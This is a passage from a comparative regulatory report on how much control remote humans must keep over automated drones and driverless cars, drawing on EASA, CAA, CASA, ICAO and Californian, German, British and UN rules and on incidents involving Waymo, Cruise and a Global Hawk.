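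The operator does not need the second safeguard if it shows that the pilot is not in the loop, because nobody can then push the drone past its limits. EASA also accepts that automation may allow some flights in which no one can intervene. Both points support the case against manual controls, since removing the controls counts as removing a source of error.

SORA gives more credit for a human watching the sky than for a human flying the drone by hand. The air-risk score can fall by one class if the pilot or a chain of observers can see the drone and the sky around it. The operator must still document how the crew will spot and avoid traffic, but does not have to meet the performance requirements for a detect-and-avoid system. EASA assumes that an observer cannot detect an aircraft more than 3.7 kilometres away, and wants the warning to reach the pilot within 15 seconds. A helicopter flying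 at 50 metres a second would cover 3.7 kilometres in 74 seconds, so a 15-second delay would leave the pilot 59 seconds, which is plenty. The pilot would have much less time if the helicopter came out from behind a hill.

An operator that does not use observers has to show how the system detects traffic, decides what to do, sends the command, carries it out and checks the result. For low flights in quiet airspace, EASA expects the usual avoidance manoeuvre to be a rapid descent to a height where crewed aircraft never fly. This descent does not require a control stick.

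If a drone leaves its permitted airspace, the operator must end the flight immediately, through procedures, technical means or both. Where people nearby face greater risk, no single failure may take the drone beyond a buffer zone on the ground. EASA gives three examples of how to achieve this: an independent system that ends the flight, a second emergency flight controller and a tether. A "land" button that shares a radio link and a flight computer with the drone's normal controls would not qualify, because one fault could disable both.

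Up to SAIL III, operators can also use flying hours as evidence for some safeguards. EASA asks for at least 300 hours without a failure at SAIL II and 3,000 at SAIL III. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a failure show that the drone loses control less than about once in 100 hours. At a rate of once in 100 hours, the drone would meet the target of one death per million hours only if no more than one loss of control in 10,000 killed somebody. At SAIL II, people on the ground are therefore protected mainly by how few of them there are and how little harm the drone can do, and much less by anybody's ability to regain control of it.

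The test flights must use the same procedures and crew training as the later operation. If supervisors in that operation can only order a landing, test hours flown by pilots who could steer would be poor evidence, because a pilot might have prevented some of the failures the test was supposed to reveal.

SORA also allows one pilot to fly several drones, up to a limit in the designer's flight manual, or several pilots to share a group of drones. Three pilots might share ten drones if the operator's procedures make clear which pilot is responsible at each stage. For operations such as light shows, EASA recommends looking for faults that could affect every drone at once.

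### EASA's levels for AI

SORA covers learned components and fixed automation alike, but EASA has been developing separate requirements for AI. Its roadmap of 2023 divides AI systems into three levels according to how much authority the person keeps:

- **Level 1** helps a person, for example by marking a cable on the supervisor's screen or suggesting a route round it.
- **Level 2** works in a team with a person. At level 2A it acts under the person's full authority, and at level 2B the two share authority.
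- **Level 3** makes decisions and acts on its own. At level 3A a person can still override it, and at level 3B nobody can.

If the delivery drone's learned software chooses a landing spot and the supervisor steps in only after an alert, the system comes closest to EASA's level 3A. EASA's detailed 2024 guidance stops at level 2. In November 2025 the agency opened a three-month consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with a later proposal to cover their use in particular areas of aviation. These drafts did not give manufacturers a finished route to approval, and the most independent systems were the furthest from having one.

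The EU's AI Act of 2024 sounds stricter. It requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. A delivery drone's "land" command looks very much like that button, as long as the landing site is safe.

But this duty does not apply directly to the AI that flies a drone. The Act leaves products covered by EU aviation law, including drones and their remote-control equipment, to the aviation authorities. It requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future aviation rules on AI safety components. The Commission can therefore use those rules to require human oversight of flight software, and can decide what form that oversight takes. The exemption covers the aircraft as a product, but not necessarily everything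 on board. If police used facial recognition software with a drone's camera, the Act could apply directly to that software.

### Britain's exception for lost links

Britain kept the EU regulation when it left the Union, so its definition of autonomous operation is the same. Guidance added by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, classes a flight as automated, not autonomous, if the drone follows programmed instructions while the pilot "is still able to intervene in the flight". A drone that flies home by itself after losing its link is not autonomous either, because it is following an emergency procedure programmed in advance.

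This exception is sensible, because otherwise every drone with a radio fault would break the rules on autonomous flight. But it means the legal label describes how the operator planned the flight, not what anyone can do at a given moment.

A military crash described by Marchbank shows how awkward the boundary between human and automated control can be. In August 2021 an RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, had been flying for 14 hours when the workstation controlling it froze. The aircraft was programmed to return to base in such a failure, but the pilot did not cut the link, so it was too high on its return, missed the runway and flew into the ground in North Dakota. Investigators found that the aircraft would have descended normally if the pilot had used the one useful intervention left, which was to cut the link and give the automation full control.

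Britain has its own version of the SORA risk assessment, which took effect on 23 April 2025, according to sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025). Its target is in principle the same as the EU's. UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* states that drones should pose no more risk to outsiders than crewed aviation does. The CAA also credits designs that catch mistakes. UK CAA's *OSO 19* gives the example of a crew that loads a package badly, so that it might fall off in flight, and lists safety pins and functional tests among the possible remedies. Manual control after take-off would do little about such an error.

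Wing's drones carry blood samples between the rooftops of two National Health Service hospitals in London, according to Raju. If Wing runs these flights as it runs its American ones, the CAA has accepted a supervisor without a joystick for flights over a crowded city. Raju also lists a SAIL II authorisation for Wing's European operations, with no observers for its main flights, but does not say which countries it covers. Under the EU version, SAIL II would not have required Wing to prove that its drones were protected against a pilot's mistaken inputs.

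### Australia's approvals come before its standards

Australian regulations also treat a drone as autonomous if the pilot cannot intervene in the management of the flight, and an operator needs approval from the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) to launch one. In the longer term, CASA plans to recognise industry-agreed technical standards for highly automated drones, which it expects to publish between 2026 and 2031, according to Marchbank. The FAA plans to rely on industry standards in a similar way under Part 108.

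CASA approved large operations without waiting for those standards. In 2022, Wing was making more than 1,000 deliveries a day in Logan, near Brisbane. Raju reports that Wing's Australian operator's certificate, which includes the 1:50 pilot-to-drone ratio, sets no limit on launch sites per pilot and requires no observers for its main flights. Nobody could steer 50 drones by hand at once, so CASA must have been satisfied that the drones could do nearly all the flying. The certificate is good evidence that CASA accepts supervision without continuous hand-flying. It is weaker evidence that CASA would accept this for a drone that can only land, because Wing's supervisors can also pause launches and its drones can return home by themselves.

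Approving operators one at a time lets CASA examine each company closely, but a new company cannot easily tell from Wing's approval which features persuaded the regulator. A published standard would specify, for example, whether a supervisor needs a "hold" command as well as "land".

### ICAO's standards for remotely piloted aircraft

Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that established ICAO, requires pilotless aircraft to have special authorisation from every country they fly over. Countries must also ensure that these flights are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft". The article does not specify whether a person or a machine should control the aircraft. AviationHunt's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS)* explains that the article covers every kind of uncrewed aircraft, from remotely piloted to fully autonomous.

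ICAO's detailed standards cover remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, and many became applicable on 26 November 2026. One new part, described in ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, requires operators to hold a certificate similar in purpose to an airline's. It supports flights in controlled airspace and at controlled airports, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*. Freight News reports that the certification standards also cover the station the pilot works from. Other standards cover the security and radio frequencies of the command link, according to a summary by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

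The package is incomplete where it matters most for intervention. Unmanned Airspace reports that ICAO is still finalising its provisions on detect and avoid, command-link procedures, and fitting drones into air traffic control. A company can therefore get an international operator's certificate before ICAO has settled how the company's drones should avoid other aircraft or what should happen when the link fails.

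ICAO deliberately left fully autonomous aircraft out of its standards for remotely piloted aircraft. Its manual on remotely piloted aircraft defines an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow the pilot to intervene in managing the flight, and the standards are written for flights with a remote pilot. An autonomous aircraft can still cross a border under Article 8, but only with permission from each country involved, and no comparable international standards exist for it to meet.

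### The drone that can only land

Under all four systems, ordering a landing probably counts as intervening because it changes what the aircraft does, but it is harder to say whether that is enough of an intervention.

| Authority | Is the flight autonomous? | Must the supervisor be able to steer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably not | Not under the general duties for authorised flights, though some of SORA's wording points the other way |
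| Britain | Probably not | The definition requires only an ability to "intervene", which the CAA does not spell out |
| Australia | Probably not | Wing's approval suggests not, but the standards are still to come |
| ICAO | Probably not | Unclear, and mostly relevant if the drone crosses a border |

In the EU, the supervisor's main duties are to avoid crewed aircraft and to discontinue a dangerous flight. The "Land" command lets the supervisor discontinue a flight. Whether it also lets them avoid crewed aircraft depends, as with UPS's drones, on how early they are warned and how fast the drone descends. Descending from 60 metres to 15 takes 22.5 seconds at two metres per second but nine seconds at five metres per second, so an authority worried about this drone could ask for a faster descent instead of a control stick.

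Landing can also endanger people. Over a motorway or a school playground, the supervisor would have to choose between letting a faulty flight continue and landing the drone among people. The European Commission's regulation requires the pilot to discontinue a flight that endangers people, but it does not specifically address cases where the only available way to do so also endangers them. A "hold" command would often help, and it would not require manual controls either.

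Other parts of the EU texts are hard to apply to this drone. Every pilot in the specific category must be competent to "manage the unmanned aircraft flight path and automation", but this supervisor can only order the drone to land. SORA's exemption for a pilot who is not "in the loop" could apply, but EASA does not define the phrase there, and a person who can order a landing is arguably on the loop. If the company posted observers to get credit for their visual lookout, the flight would fall under a definition in which the pilot has "direct control of the UAS at all times". A strict authority could read that as ruling out a land-only drone, although the same drone might qualify without observers if its own detect-and-avoid system was good enough.

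ICAO's definition of a remote pilot leaves a similar question open. If the drone carries medicine across the Irish border, from the EU into the United Kingdom, the flight is international and the definition becomes relevant. It describes a remote pilot as a person with duties essential to the flight who "manipulates the flight controls, as appropriate, during flight time". If the "land" command is a flight control, the supervisor is a remote pilot who uses it when appropriate. If it is not, ICAO's standards for remotely piloted aircraft fit the drone poorly, and the company would depend on whatever terms Ireland and the United Kingdom agreed to under Article 8.

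Few cases have forced regulators to choose between these readings. *Scaling up drone operations*, a 2026 article from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, describes most drone flights outside the United States as still exceptions rather than routine. The article predicts that as traffic grows, pilots and flight coordinators will find it harder to make changes during a flight, and that most systems for managing drone traffic will become fully autonomous. Its main interviewee works for Wing, which would benefit from that shift. If the prediction is right, authorities will have to decide what "able to intervene" means for supervisors who can intervene in any drone's flight but have almost no time to choose which one.

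## How road-vehicle regulators separate remote help from remote driving

When a fallen tree blocks a driverless taxi, its software can send a question to a person in an office, who may suggest a way round. Road-vehicle regulators generally don't count that person as driving, provided the software keeps control of the steering and brakes and remains responsible for avoiding collisions. This test, which takes most of its vocabulary from one engineering standard, is clearer than aviation's "able to intervene".

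### The driving task and its six levels

The standard is J3016, or SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels:

- **Level 0:** A person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car.
- **Level 1:** Software either steers or controls the speed.
- **Level 2:** Software does both, but a person watches the road and must correct it immediately.
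- **Level 3:** Software drives in certain conditions, and a person takes over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** Software drives in certain areas or conditions and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong.
- **Level 5:** Software does the same wherever a person could drive.

From Level 3 upwards, software performs the whole "dynamic driving task" while it is engaged. California law, in the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, defines this task as steering, braking, watching for hazards, responding to them and planning manoeuvres, all in real time. The definition excludes strategic choices, such as the destination and waypoints. Applied to a delivery drone, it would cover dodging a cable but not choosing another route home. A European Union regulation on automated vehicles also separates out the lowest layer, described as "micro-changes" to the vehicle's motion.

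The 2021 revision of J3016 added two kinds of remote support. In remote assistance, a person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when it can't handle a situation alone. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* explains that in remote driving, the person takes over tasks such as braking, steering and acceleration. A remote assistant might draw a path round a fallen tree, but the car decides when to move and brakes if a cyclist appears, whereas a remote driver has to see the cyclist and press the brake.

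The British Standards Institution draws a stricter boundary, excluding any "immediate safety critical interventions" from its definition of remote assistance (BSI, 2023). It also notes that remote driving "is not driving automation", so a car with nobody inside is not self-driving if someone is steering it from an office.

### How a Waymo car gets help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only advise, and that a lorry that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo's reply gives the most detail. If one of its cars comes up behind a lorry unloading in a narrow street, the process is roughly this:

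1. The car's software sends a request, and Waymo's system assigns it to a free agent with the right training.
2. The car keeps driving, or waits, and continues to look for its own solution. It usually finds one before the agent answers.
3. If it doesn't, the agent answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The software compares the advice with what its sensors show, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.
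5. The agent returns to the pool and may next help a different car.

Waymo's agents don't watch the cars between requests and cannot drive them, with one exception. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specialist can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo says it has never used this option outside training.

Tesla goes further by letting its staff, as a last resort, remotely drive a stationary car away at up to 10 miles an hour. Engineers have measured a half-second delay in remote driving, during which a car at that speed travels about 2.2 metres. That delay is tolerable when moving a stranded car out of a junction, but would not be in traffic.

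Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo says only that a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). At the same ratio, it would need about 470 agents on duty, although it expects requests per mile to keep falling.

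### When the advice is wrong

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's staffing is little guide to the frequency. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars make 400,000 trips in that time, or 34 per agent-hour. If each request took 30 seconds, an agent could answer 120 an hour, so the staff could handle up to 3.5 requests per trip, though the actual number could be far lower.

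Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told AutoVision News in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that the danger is a car that needs help and doesn't request it. He said frequent requests might make a service expensive, but he doesn't think they are a safety problem in themselves. He is right if the answers are reliable, but if one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a fleet that makes 100,000 requests a week gets 100 wrong answers each week.

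One such answer led a car to pass a school bus illegally. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo had reported a recall over the same kind of incident a month earlier.

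The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or had received old pictures over a slow link. Neither is a likely explanation, since the agent was in Michigan and the car was standing still. The office had better reason to question the companies' assurance that their software would reject dangerous advice. Software can reject a path that runs into a cyclist it has detected. But this car requested help because its software was uncertain about the bus, so it had no firm conclusion to check the agent's advice against. The software's check on human advice is therefore weakest in the cases where it most needs human help.

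The United States has no federal standards for remote helpers for autonomous vehicles. Senator Markey has called for federal oversight, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### The Cruise crash

The best-known failure of an automated safe stop happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the road, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the procedure was to clear the lane. The taxi then pulled towards the kerb with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

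No remote worker ordered or approved the pull-over. The car alerted Cruise's remote assistance centre after the collision but moved without waiting for an answer. An early video clip the staff received showed the impact but not the dragging, according to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Even with live video, nobody could have done much once the car started moving, because the dragging lasted only a few seconds.

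The car had already stopped once, though. If it had stayed there until a person had looked through its cameras or spoken to someone at the scene, it might not have dragged her. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica and stopped in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reports. The student had minor injuries.

That order is safer, but Waymo does not guarantee it. Waymo's letter says its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from a person. Cruise's car followed a similar rule. The letter doesn't explain how a Waymo car would check that nobody was trapped beneath it.

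Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. It acted after claims that Cruise had presented video of the crash but paused it before the dragging, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in late 2024.

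### Four legal designs

**Germany** has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, under what its law calls technical supervision. The technical supervisor is a named individual who need not watch the vehicle continuously but must respond when it signals. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is over a solid white line, the vehicle must stop safely rather than break the rule on its own. It can then propose crossing the line and send the supervisor enough information to judge the proposal. Even if the supervisor approves, the vehicle must not cross if doing so would endanger anyone. The supervisor can also switch off the automation at any time, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop.

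The vehicle's owner is liable for injuries even when not at fault. The owner's insurance must also cover the supervisor, who is liable only for their own mistakes. This partly protects the supervisor from becoming what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

Germany treats remote driving separately, in an ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. A person at a control station steers the car within an approved area and is legally its driver. If the connection fails, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. So even a remotely driven car needs some automation, for the same reason that a hand-flown drone needs a lost-link procedure.

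**Britain** passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but much of it still depends on regulations, and in 2025 the government aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A company therefore cannot meet the test by having a remote worker watch each car, ready to stop it immediately.

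A company must be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. A "user-in-charge", a person on board who could take over, is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. On trips without one, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, which is close to what got Cruise into trouble.

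British law is less settled on remote driving. In 2023 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended banning it beyond line of sight unless a company had special permission. It also thought remote drivers should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection.

**California** adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that require a remote driver to hold a permit and to have had a driving licence for at least three years, with a good record. A remote assistant needs only a valid licence and training for the requests they handle. According to the California State Assembly, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has confirmed that a foreign licence is enough. Both drivers and assistants must be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. An assistant can thus stop the car without being able to steer it, much like a drone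 supervisor who can only order the drone to land.

Remote staff must answer emergency services within 30 seconds. If officials close an area, the company has two minutes to order its fleet to leave or avoid it. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to show that it can pay damages for collisions its vehicles cause. Police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, but the rules set no penalty for it. The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours, whereas its only formal option against Cruise was to suspend or revoke a permit.

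The United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations on automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations set common safety requirements and a shared way to test whether vehicles meet them. The version called Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and then circulated it, and countries have six months from that notice to object.

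The UN text is the vaguest of the four about remote staff. It refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Under the proposal, the drafters would distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Final proposals for the next round of amendments are due by January 2029, so manufacturers may have to rely on national definitions until then.

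| Rules | Who must be reachable | What that person may command | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, driverless vehicles | A technical supervisor | Approve a proposed manoeuvre or switch the automation off | The owner, even without fault; the supervisor for their own mistakes |
| Germany, remote driving | A remote driver, throughout the trip | Steering, braking and acceleration | The owner, and the driver if at fault |
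| Britain, trips without a user-in-charge | A licensed operator | Mostly left to later regulations | The insurer pays first; the companies face penalties |
| California | Remote staff, within 30 seconds for emergency services | Assistants can advise or stop the car; remote drivers can also steer | The manufacturer must be able to pay for collisions its vehicles cause |
| UN regulation | No clearly defined role | Only "remote termination" has a definition | Left to national law |

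### Who would count as a drone's driver

Some drone jobs fit the road categories easily. A bridge inspector who hand-flies a drone corresponds to a remote driver. Manna's pilot, who confirms that nobody is below before the drone delivers, is a remote assistant, because the drone waits for the answer. Wing's supervisors act as dispatchers when they pause launches before a storm.

The UPS pilot with four commands is a less obvious case, but arguably counts as a remote driver under California's definition for road vehicles. That definition covers anyone who remotely performs even part of the driving task, which includes responding to hazards in real time. When the radar shows a helicopter approaching, the UPS pilot must notice the warning and order the drone to land in time. The job resembles remote assistance in other ways, since the pilot has no control stick and cannot change the drone's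 route.

Road-vehicle regulators put less weight on whether the remote person has a stick than on whether the vehicle would stay safe if that person did nothing. The same test would be useful for the proposed Part 108 rule, which requires a flight coordinator to intervene if necessary to keep a flight safe. If the drone can avoid a helicopter without the coordinator, the coordinator is an assistant and needs no manual controls. If it can't, the coordinator is doing part of the flying, and the FAA has to make sure they have enough warning, information and training to do it with the commands available.

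### Stopping a car and stopping a drone

Road rules can leave so much to software partly because a car can usually stop. California calls the safe state a "minimal risk condition" and defines it as stable and stopped. A parked car uses little energy and can wait for hours, so a slow answer from a remote assistant normally causes only delay.

Stopping in the wrong place can still be dangerous. A driver approaching a stationary car at 30 metres a second, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs 120 metres to stop. If the car is just past a bend, the driver may not see it from that far away. A stopped car can also block an ambulance or a railway crossing, and California now makes companies report whether an immobilised car did either.

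When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo said afterwards that its cars can treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes send a person a request to confirm, and that the outage had caused a surge in these requests. One agent for every 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary day, but this single event created a queue, as a storm could for someone supervising many drones.

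A drone in that queue would have run out of energy. Suppose a multirotor is hovering at 60 metres with three minutes of battery left. It needs 30 seconds to descend at 2 metres a second, so a person has at most 150 seconds to answer, including any time on hold. Waymo's usual reply would arrive in time, and so would one that met California's 30-second limit for emergency calls. A reply after 53 minutes would come more than 50 minutes after the drone had to start descending. A winged drone that cannot hover also uses energy while it waits, because it has to keep circling.

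A rule on remote assistance for drones would therefore need a deadline for the person's answer and a safe action for the drone to take if no answer comes in time. The drone would also have to start that action while it still had enough energy to reach a suitable landing place, since it might be over a motorway.
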